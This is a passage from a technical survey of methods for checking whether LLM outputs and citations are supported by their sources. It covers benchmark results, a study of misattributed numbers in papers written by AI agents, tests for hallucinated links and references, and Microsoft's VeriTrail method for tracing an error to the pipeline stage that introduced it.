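At the same threshold of 0.5, AlignScore rejected two-thirds of the correct citations and DeBERTa-NLI accepted nearly a third of the wrong ones. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using labelled examples from the pipeline's own documents. The table does not rank the methods fairly, because the trained models received only machine-read text, while the prompted models and AtomCite also received the page image. It does show how a verifier's performance suffers when a stamp or table cell is missing from the text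 it receives.

Prompted models have no visible threshold, but their instructions have a similar effect, as does a rule for combining judges. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it, so it rejects fewer correct claims but accepts more wrong ones.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

Developers often compare verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection that *MiniCheck* assembled from existing datasets with human labels. It now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims, each paired with a document. The sources include news articles, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia passages. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so a verifier that accepts every claim scores 50%.

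As of 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.45%, from nimble-v4-max, and the top five systems were within about one point of each other. All five are "decision models", a type released in 2026 that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose model. They sell the product, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim. Its 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the difference between it and nimble-v4-max is within the margin of error.

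The averages conceal different habits. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the three models inside GauntletScore and the full system had these error rates:

| Verifier | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 10.5% | 32.2% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 11.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model C | 20.3% | 20.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% | 80.0% |

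Models A and C differ by only one point in balanced accuracy, but A lets through about 50% more wrong claims than C. C may be the better choice, despite its extra false alarms, for a pipeline in which accepting a wrong claim passes an error to the next step.

Performance also varies greatly with the kind of text. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, all the leading systems scored between 59% and 61%. On news summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore reached 76.5%, while the six highest-ranked systems scored between 64% and 68%. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 of these summaries that model A alone misjudged, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. This fits the case for splitting long passages, although the set contains only 57 unsupported summaries, and AI agents, not people, sorted the errors.

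A checker can have a high score even when most of the claims it flags are supported. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in the collection, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 84.9% of the supported claims and flagged 90.8% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. Those rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so about one flag in three was correct.

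The benchmark also supplies each claim with its document, so the verifier doesn't have to extract claims or find evidence. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested 16 language models on all the stages and found significant discrepancies between their accuracy on verdicts alone and their ability to check a claim from start to finish. A leaderboard score is therefore evidence about only one step of the task check, and the whole check may perform worse.

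### Partly supported claims

AtomCite's results on natural errors show which claims are hardest to judge. Qian and colleagues had six models answer questions about scanned documents and cite the pages they used. They then compared the citations with known answer locations and had two people review the disputed cases. This produced a set of 1,909 citation errors and 450 citations that people had confirmed as correct.

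AtomCite detected 97.3% to 98.6% of the 1,909 errors, depending on the model it used. It caught every claim that the cited page didn't support at all, but missed roughly 11% to 21% of the 240 claims that the page partly supported. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct citations with Gemini or Claude and 12% with GPT.

The overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. Most of the errors here were citations to a page that did not support the claim at all, which are easier to detect. A task result with four details correct and a fifth wrong is closer to the 240 hard errors. These rates come from a pool of suspected errors, so they do not measure how often AtomCite would be right about citations in general.

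### Auditing the verdicts in cardiology

Most pipeline evaluations assume that every claim the verifier flags is wrong and every claim it accepts is correct. Masimov and colleagues checked both assumptions. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared them with passages from four European heart guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search set-ups, then examined all 606 flags from the first round of checking.

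Of these flags, 284 (47%) marked a claim that contradicted the guideline. In 235 cases the guideline agreed with the claim and the verifier was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to an outside source and did not directly contradict the guidelines, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the actual number.

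To find errors among the accepted claims, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 300 of them again. It disputed 11. A clinician then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), as were two of the 89 others (2.2%). Since the review included every disputed claim but only some of the rest, the overall estimate has to weight the two groups by their true sizes:

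(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) ≈ 3.2%.

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, because it rests on five errors and one clinician's judgement.

This 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims, of which the researchers estimate 452 were wrong, and the verifier caught another 284 wrong claims. The false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepted, was therefore about 61%, although the interval for the estimate runs from 25% to 77%. The comparison is rough because the clinician judged whether claims were clinically correct, while the audit checked whether they contradicted the guidelines. Still, a low error rate among accepted claims may reflect a good first draft more than a good verifier.

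The five errors all differed only slightly from the source. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170, and another put a recommendation in a stronger class than the guideline does. The researchers believe that a program comparing numbers and recommendation strengths would have caught four of the five, but they have not tested one.

Disagreement between the two judges was useful for finding errors. A person who reviewed only the disputed claims would read fewer than 4% of the accepted claims and, by the weighted figures, find about a third of the errors. The other two-thirds were in claims that both judges had approved. The second judge was also the model that wrote the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them.

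### What two verifiers found in the same answers

An audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarizes Reddit comments, shows how much a measured error rate depends on the verifier. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split a sample of its answers into claims and checked 2,000 of them against the comments the answer quoted, other comments from its listed sources, and the eight most similar comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown. They used two verifiers, a later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

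MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Their agreement was moderate on the quoted comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.09 on the retrieved comments that the answer had not shown.

No person labelled these claims, so the audit does not show which verifier was closer to the truth. The two rates could even be consistent with the same true rate. With *p*, *d* and *f* again standing for the share of claims that are wrong, the share of those that the verifier catches and its false rejection rate, it flags a share

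*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Two verifiers with different error rates could produce the published figures from identical answers. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the claims were unsupported. A strict verifier that caught 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 22% of the supported ones would flag 28.8% of all claims. A lenient verifier that caught 60% and wrongly flagged 5.6% would flag 11.0%.

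Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate,

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

provided that someone has measured *d* and *f* on similar claims. Rates from a public benchmark may not carry over, as the variation between datasets in LLM-AggreFact shows. Without such measurements, a statement that 11% of a pipeline's claims are unsupported describes the pipeline and the verifier together. Comparisons that use one verifier throughout are safer. In the Reddit audit, both verifiers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance, and Goyal and colleagues put more trust in that ordering than in either percentage. A comparison can still mislead if the verifier is stricter with one kind of text than another.

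### Errors in the human labels

Measuring *d* and *f* requires trusted labels, usually from people. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that such labels are often more lenient than the definition of faithfulness, which allows no unsupported claims. Annotators who give one label to a whole summary seem to accept it when most of it is right.

The researchers had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the lowest, which follows the strict definition, or the average. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. A model's own mistakes could create this pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest score more than the average. To check this, a person labelled 492 sentences. The models' error rates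 were low enough to rule out that explanation under the researchers' statistical assumptions.

A manual review provided more direct evidence. In one group of LLM-AggreFact summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of those that people had labelled faithful. In the other three benchmarks, the share was 2% to 14%. An annotator examined the flagged sentences in up to 25 such summaries per benchmark and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unfaithful. The pattern also appeared within single sentences that contained several facts.

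These labels penalise a verifier for catching small errors. If a summary has one wrong sentence out of five but is labelled "faithful", a verifier loses a point for rejecting it and gains one for overlooking the error. Mistakes in the labels may therefore account for some of the gap between the leading scores on LLM-AggreFact and 100%. Such labels also reward accepting a claim that is only partly supported, as AtomCite did, so a developer who tunes a threshold to them could make that error more common.

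Automatic labels can also mark correct citations as wrong. Qian and colleagues first labelled a citation as wrong if a text search did not find the answer on the cited page. People then reviewed the disputed cases and found that 450 of the 2,468 supposed errors were correct citations. Under the automatic labels, a version of AtomCite that used only machine-read text scored higher than the version that also used page images. The human labels reversed the ranking, because the text-only version had wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of the correct citations, and those flags had counted as successes under the automatic labels.

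## Whether the evidence is the right evidence

A verifier can compare a claim with a passage correctly and still approve a wrong answer, because the passage may be the wrong evidence. The passage may contain the claimed number but use it for something else, as when the City B document gave 540 tonnes as a target for 2030. A report may cite a page that does not exist, or one that covers the topic without containing the claim, and a check that looks only for a citation or a related page will miss the error. Or the page may contain the claim but be mistaken, out of date or picked because it suits the conclusion.

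### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied research papers by nine AI agents, each of which had run experiments on fifteen open problems in the computational and physical sciences. A judge model had failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. To find out whether the agents had invented their numbers, the researchers took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the origin of each one in the agents' files.

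| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but only as something else | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting or an extraction error) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the files, but as values for something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker could certify, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six are not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

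One paper gave its new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a standard deviation as if it were an error rate. A third reported that a cost rose by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

The obvious automated test, searching the files for the number, accepts most such errors. It passed 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other. When the researchers shifted numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files. An agent's files can hold thousands of numbers, so most short decimals appear somewhere in them.

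These figures come from one benchmark, and the balance between misattributed and invented numbers could differ in reports based on web pages. The opportunity for misattribution is much the same, though, because a company's annual report may give revenue for several years, divisions and currencies.

### Matching the label as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number as well as its value. It is an ordinary program with no language model.

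The program collects the numbers in the paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. With each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels, such as column headers and file names. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number in them doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

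A result matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. The program then scores how well the words around the two agree. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words labelling the result, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of long, general labels, which would otherwise overlap with almost any sentence. The program keeps the best-scoring match if its score is at least 0.12.

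The last step guards against coincidental matches. The program creates ten decoys by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program scores each decoy in the same sentence and certifies the original number only if it scores better than all ten, because a match is weak evidence if a nearby value fits the sentence equally well.

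In one paper, the sentence "the high-density half-chain entropy rises ... to 0.8749 bits" matched two results. The better one had the value 0.87487 and the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the program did not certify the number. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

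Over both samples, the program certified 85 numbers, and annotators had traced 78 of them (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, annotators had traced 27 of the 29 certified numbers, but the program certified only about 23% of the results reported in those papers.

The word score and the decoys protect against different errors. Adding the word score to a plain search raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further, but the program then certified 1.3% of deliberately altered values, down from 18.9%. That protection would matter most if an agent did invent a number.

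The 540-tonne figure shows a weakness in this design. The published program skips whole numbers, but suppose an adapted version checks a note giving 540 as "City B bus emissions 2024 tonnes". The document labels 540 as "City B bus emissions 2030 target tonnes". The two sets share five words out of eight, and the score is 5 / (√8 × √6), or 0.72. The score gives no extra weight to the words that differ, and no decoy appears in the document, so the program certifies the wrong number. A safer rule here would start from the label, look up City B's emissions for 2024, find 720 and compare that with the note. This works well for tables, where each quantity has a clear label, but is harder to apply to ordinary prose.

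### Why "not certified" does not mean "false"

Annotators traced most of the numbers that the program failed to certify. In the papers set aside for the final test, they traced 19 of 31 (57% after correcting for the sampling), and in the earlier sample they traced 61 of 95 (72% after correction). A pipeline that deleted every uncertified number would therefore delete more correct numbers than wrong ones.

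Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, the program found the right result but the word score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers at once. In six, neighbouring values fitted equally well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. In the other 18, another entry scored higher than the right one. None of these reasons is related to whether the number is correct.

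The researchers also gave the task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the passage from the paper, the three best matches and the annotators' instructions. Of the numbers that had played no part in tuning either method, 94 were traceable and 35 were not:

| Check | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted numbers that were traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 94% | 0% | 94 of 127 |
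| Context-and-decoy program | 17% | 46% | 51 of 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31% | 3% | 91 of 102 |
| Program and model both accept | 3% | 46% | 51 of 52 |

The model and the program were each right about 89% of the numbers they accepted. The model accepted far more numbers, so it let through more wrong ones as well as more correct ones. Requiring both to agree removed five of the program's six mistakes without losing any traceable numbers. The model also accepted 50 numbers that the program had not certified, and 40 of those were traceable.

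Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the program certify what it can and the model sort the rest for human review. The last row of the table supports a stricter version, in which the model also reads the numbers the program has certified. The comparison slightly overstates the model's performance, because the program found the candidate matches.

Spot checks on a few headline numbers may mislead. The benchmark's judge had only about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and it rated papers by the agent opus-5.5 almost as highly as those by sol-5.6. The program certified 63% of the numbers in sol-5.6's papers but only 14% in opus-5.5's. The judge and the program may disagree because opus-5.5 reports its main results accurately but its other numbers less reliably, though nobody has labelled enough of its numbers to confirm this.

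### Whether the cited source exists

Agents that write reports from the web cite pages instead of result files, and some of those pages do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in answer to 100 research queries. If a link failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted the link as invented if they found no copy, since a link with an archived copy had probably worked once.

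Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, depending on the model, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. The archive does not hold every page that has existed, so some of the "invented" links may have led to real pages.

The study's two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so the problem does not seem inherent in long research.

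Broken links are comparatively easy to fix because links are easy to test. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another count from the same experiment lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, so its true rate may be higher than 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

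References to academic papers need a different test, because a reference can combine a real title with the wrong authors or year. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up each reference and compares its details with published records. On references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 correct ones, so about three in four of its flags were right. At the same error rates, only about one in four would be right if 2% of references were faulty, which is the share of invented entries that *HALLMARK* used.

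General-purpose models did worse, and their error rates changed sharply between test sets. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 48% of the correct references from real manuscripts, but none of the 3,586 correct references in a cleaner set, where the researchers had made the faulty references themselves.

### Whether the page supports the claim

A working link to the right organisation can still lead to a page that contradicts the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI-written investment report. The report stated that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had closed its investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the regulator's own page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November. A verifier has to read the timetable to find the mistake, because the link works and no source on the case is more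 authoritative.

The same study found true claims that readers could not confirm from the citations. One report correctly valued the takeover of the software company Ansys at about $35 billion, but the page it linked to had apparently never existed. Another correctly gave Amazon's number of shares but cited a page that does not mention it.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues separately checked whether each citation in reports by 14 models had a working link, led to a page on the same topic as the claim, and supported the claim's specific facts. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. All its links worked and 93.7% of its pages were on topic, but they supported only 47.7% of its claims.

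The method may understate how many claims are supported. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last one. The judge, a language model, also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Haque and colleagues, who used different rules and counted inaccessible pages separately, found support for 53% to 86% of claims in one set of reports by four research agents. The percentages depend on the method, but both studies found many claims with working links that did not support them.

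When models searched more, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, with more than half of that drop occurring as the limit rose from 2 to 10. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Throughout, the links still worked and the cited pages were on topic. The researchers believe the models mixed up facts as the number of sources grew. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

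A verifier that reads only the agents' notes would miss many of these errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which looks for citations lost or garbled between agents, annotators compare report sentences with the notes and are told not to open the cited pages. If a note already contained the February date, the date would pass that check.

### Checking against the wider record

A page can fully support a claim and still be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A hypothetical report could cite one trial in which a drug worked and leave out four in which it did not, and every sentence would still match its citation. Checking citations also leaves uncited claims unchecked.

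A list of trusted websites is an easy safeguard. Haque and colleagues rated company filings and major news agencies as high-trust sources, and posts on X as low-trust. In one set of OpenAI's reports, 88% of the links were high-trust, compared with 55% of Grok's. Such a list gives some indication of a site's usual quality, but the regulator's page would have passed this check.

A more thorough verifier searches for evidence itself. The agent described in *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts checkable statements, cited or uncited, from a report and searches the web for each one. It labels a statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it and "unknown" if there is too little evidence. Across 900 reports from the 2025 versions of nine research systems, the share of statements labelled right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for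 Manus.

For every system, "unknown" was more common than "wrong". The average Gemini report contained 87 checkable statements, of which 67 were right, 4 wrong and 16 unknown. Counting the unknown statements as wrong would make Gemini's reports look five times as inaccurate as the evidence shows. As with uncertified numbers, a failed search is a reason to look further.

Searching widely also turns up conflicting sources. When Haque and colleagues had a model check reports by human analysts in this way, it marked 4.7% of the claims from one firm as errors. The researchers checked some of these and found most came from rounding or conflicting evidence.

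Technical claims often need more than a search result's short extract. DeepFact's verifier reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks each document specific questions about details that the summary may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is still thin. Huang and colleagues tested it on 621 claims from AI-written research reports, using GPT-4.1 for every method:

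| Method | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four checkers that rely on short extracts | 58.5% | negligible |
| Best general research agent used as a verifier | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact's verifier, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact's verifier, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

With GPT-5, the accuracy of the full version rose to 87.2%.

The systems compared with DeepFact's verifier made opposite errors. The checkers that relied on extracts rejected 42% to 63% of the supported claims, often because their searches found nothing. The best research agent rejected only about 1%, but judging by its published scores, it accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported claims. It tended to treat a page on the right topic as support. DeepFact's verifier rejected 12% of the supported claims and accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported ones.

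DeepFact's verifier may have had an advantage, because earlier versions of it had helped to revise the test's answers. Specialists approved every change, but they were choosing between their own earlier answer and one the verifier had proposed. The verifier's lead is so large that this advantage is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Specialists as the standard of truth

Those revisions were necessary because the specialists' first answers were poor. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had introduced an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, into 120 of these and had confirmed the other 23 against their sources.

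Without a model's proposals, the specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly and made 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the claims were correct, so at least 33 of the mistakes came from accepting some of the 120 false ones. This shows that specialists can overlook many errors in their own subject. It does not show how often they go wrong in everyday work, because the test contained far more false claims than an ordinary report would.

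The specialists then reviewed the same claims three more times. Each time, a stronger AI agent proposed corrections with evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept them. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then to about 85% and finally to 90.9%. (The researchers count the unaided attempt as the first of four rounds.) The published percentages for the first review translate into these counts:

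| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, and ended up more accurate than either had been alone. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. Some of the overall gain may come from the extra time the specialists spent on the claims. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent's help.

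This is a problem for anyone who measures a verifier against human labels. On these 143 claims, a perfect verifier would have scored 60.8% accuracy against the specialists' first answers. Simpler tasks have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the study of misattributed numbers, one annotator labelled 20 numbers a second time without seeing the first labels, and only 75% of the labels matched. Every change was towards "wrong source", which suggests the first labels were too generous.

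Reviewing the claims on which a verifier and a human label disagree can correct wrong labels, but it favours the verifier. Huang and colleagues did this for two older collections of labelled claims, and their verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. This kind of review can only raise the score, because it never examines claims on which the verifier and the label are both wrong.

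The evaluation of DeepResearchEval's checker has the same limitation. The checker agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. Wang and colleagues had a reviewer re-examine 20 of the disagreements, and the reviewer found the checker right in 70% of them. But the reviewer had help from GPT-5.2, a model from the same family as the checker, and the two models may share some mistakes.

Human labels are still useful if someone measures how accurate they are. Claims with known answers, hidden among the others, give an estimate of the annotators' error rate. Storing the evidence with each label lets others challenge the label later. A random sample of cases where the verifier and the annotator agree should go through the same review as the disagreements, preferably by a person or model that had no part in the first verdict.

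## Tracing an unsupported statement back to the step that introduced it

When a verifier finds an unsupported statement in the combined summary, the developer still has to work out which step to repair. Suppose the bus pipeline has four stages: the city documents, a note on each city, a table that merges the notes, and the summary. The summary reports that City B's buses emitted 540 tonnes in 2024, but the City B document gives 540 tonnes as the target for 2030. The note may have given the wrong year, the table may have dropped the words "2030 target", or the final LLM call may have misread the table. Each error needs a different repair, and comparing the summary with the document doesn't show which one occurred.

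Checking a statement against each intermediate output separately can flag a correct claim that depends on several outputs. The claim that City C made the largest cut by share, for example, follows from the notes on all three cities, but no single note supports it. Metropolitansky and Larson point out this weakness, and also that checking every output separately can be prohibitively expensive when a pipeline produces many of them.

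### The pipeline as a graph

Their own method, VeriTrail, developed at Microsoft Research and released in 2025, starts from a record of which text went into which step. It represents this record as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a passage of text, and an arrow runs from one passage to another if the first was part of the input to the step that produced the second. If a single call summarises five passages of a book, the graph has six nodes, one for each passage and one for the summary. The source passages have no arrows leading into them, and the final output has none leading out. Every node also has a stage number that gives its place in the process.

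An arrow shows only that a model received a passage. The model may have ignored it, or the passage may not support what the model wrote. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, describes graphs whose links distinguish sources that an agent cited from sources that support the claim, and also mark relevant evidence that the agent left out. Without such links, VeriTrail has to determine the support for each claim separately.

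### Following a claim backwards

VeriTrail extracts claims from the final output with Claimify, the extraction method described earlier, and traces each claim separately. It begins with the passages that went directly into the final output and repeats three operations:

1. **Select evidence.** A program splits the passages into sentences and numbers them. A language model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or a part of it, is true or false, along with a short summary of them. The program discards any number that doesn't exist and looks up the others, so the model may choose an irrelevant sentence but can't invent one.
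2. **Give an interim verdict.** A model reads the evidence from all the passages together, which is how VeriTrail can handle the claim about City C. It judges the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If the first operation found no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
3. **Move one step back.** After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, VeriTrail turns to the inputs of the passages that supplied the evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it turns to the inputs of every passage it has just checked, in case the first operation missed something.

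The model bases its interim verdict for an intermediate passage on the summary of the evidence, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" is ambiguous by itself. For a source passage, the model reads the full text.

The walk ends when VeriTrail reaches the sources, has no passages left to check, or has given *q* "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The developer chooses *q*, and a more favourable verdict resets the count.

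To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last "fully supported" verdict before the claim failed. It attributes the error to the stage that produced the intermediate passages used as evidence for that verdict, because those passages support the claim but the text they were generated from does not. If the claim had no support at any stage, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final output.

In the bus example, the table supports the claim that City B emitted 540 tonnes in 2024. If the note behind the table reads "540 tonnes (2030 target)", the note doesn't support the claim, so VeriTrail identifies the table as the source of the error. If the note already gives 540 tonnes as the figure for 2024, the note supports the claim but the document doesn't, so VeriTrail identifies the note as the source.

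Metropolitansky and Larson give a real example from a system that answers questions about news articles. Its final answer included the claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. The partial answer used to write it said that these problems "may" contribute to weak sales, and the sentences selected from it did not mention China. One stage further back, a report linked the problems to China's electric-car market but not to its sales. With *q* = 2, VeriTrail stopped there and traced the error to the final answer, where the last call had apparently added China and dropped the "may".

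The rule doesn't always identify a single stage. If the evidence for the last "fully supported" verdict comes from passages at two stages, VeriTrail names both. If a claim never receives that verdict and some of its verdicts are "inconclusive", VeriTrail may be unable to name any stage.

### Results on books and news

Metropolitansky and Larson found no existing dataset of pipelines with every intermediate output saved, so they built two to test the method. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, produced by summarising each passage and then merging the summaries in stages. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts people, things and relationships from the articles, writes reports on groups of related items and answers questions from those reports. Its graphs had an average of 114,368 nodes.

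People judged that the sources did not fully support 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims. The news labels are less certain than they may appear, because agreement among the five annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The VeriTrail paper compares its method with ones that check a claim directly against the sources. One searches for the passages most similar to the claim and gives them to a language model. Others use trained entailment models, including a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, or give a model with a very large context window as much of the source material as it can hold.

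| Method | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: flags that were right | News: unsupported claims caught | News: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Search, then GPT-4o | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 60.4% | 29.9% | 43.3% | 75.3% |
| AlignScore | 61.5% | 26.8% | 55.1% | 37.6% |
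| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all sources | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, all or most sources | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |

The percentages for the books imply that VeriTrail caught 83 of 96 unsupported claims with *q* = 1 and raised about 105 false flags. With *q* = 3, it caught 68 and raised about 22 false flags. On the news answers, increasing *q* from 1 to 3 cut the false flags from about 93 to 13, but it also cut the number of unsupported claims caught from 114 to 71 out of 127.

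A higher *q* gives VeriTrail more chances to find evidence it overlooked, so it wrongly flags fewer claims. A higher *q* also gives the model more chances to accept a wrong claim because of a loosely related passage.

VeriTrail with *q* = 1 had a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. The search method, the best of the other methods, scored 76.5% and 74.0%. The search and entailment methods used the settings that worked best for them on each dataset, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap.

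The age of the models may explain some of VeriTrail's lead. The main runs used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the two models that read the sources directly are also old. A current model may read a whole book much more reliably than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, so the table is weak evidence of how far VeriTrail would lead today.

Tracing backwards explains only part of VeriTrail's lead. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the tracing but chose the evidence with a similarity search instead of a language model. On the news answers, the results suggested that both the tracing and the language model's choice of evidence helped. On the books, the researchers credit mainly the language model's choice of evidence, and tracing was more useful for locating errors than for detecting them.

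VeriTrail missed many errors because it read the evidence too generously. For example, it accepted a claim that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband" Harry, although the evidence showed only that she was eager to see him. It also flagged some correct claims because the evidence lacked context. It rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America because the evidence didn't include a heading, several lines earlier, that named the region.

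With GPT-4o and *q* = 1, VeriTrail cost an average of $1.22 per news claim, or about $34 for an average answer of 28 claims. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.14 per claim, or about $4 per answer. The search method cost about $0.04 per claim, but it doesn't locate errors. VeriTrail would cost far more if it had to read the whole graph, but with *q* = 1 it checked only about 0.3% of the nodes for each news claim.

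### Which stages VeriTrail named

The VeriTrail paper counts how often the method named each stage when it caught an unsupported claim. The results are averages over 13 versions of the method on the books and 15 on the news, with different models and settings.

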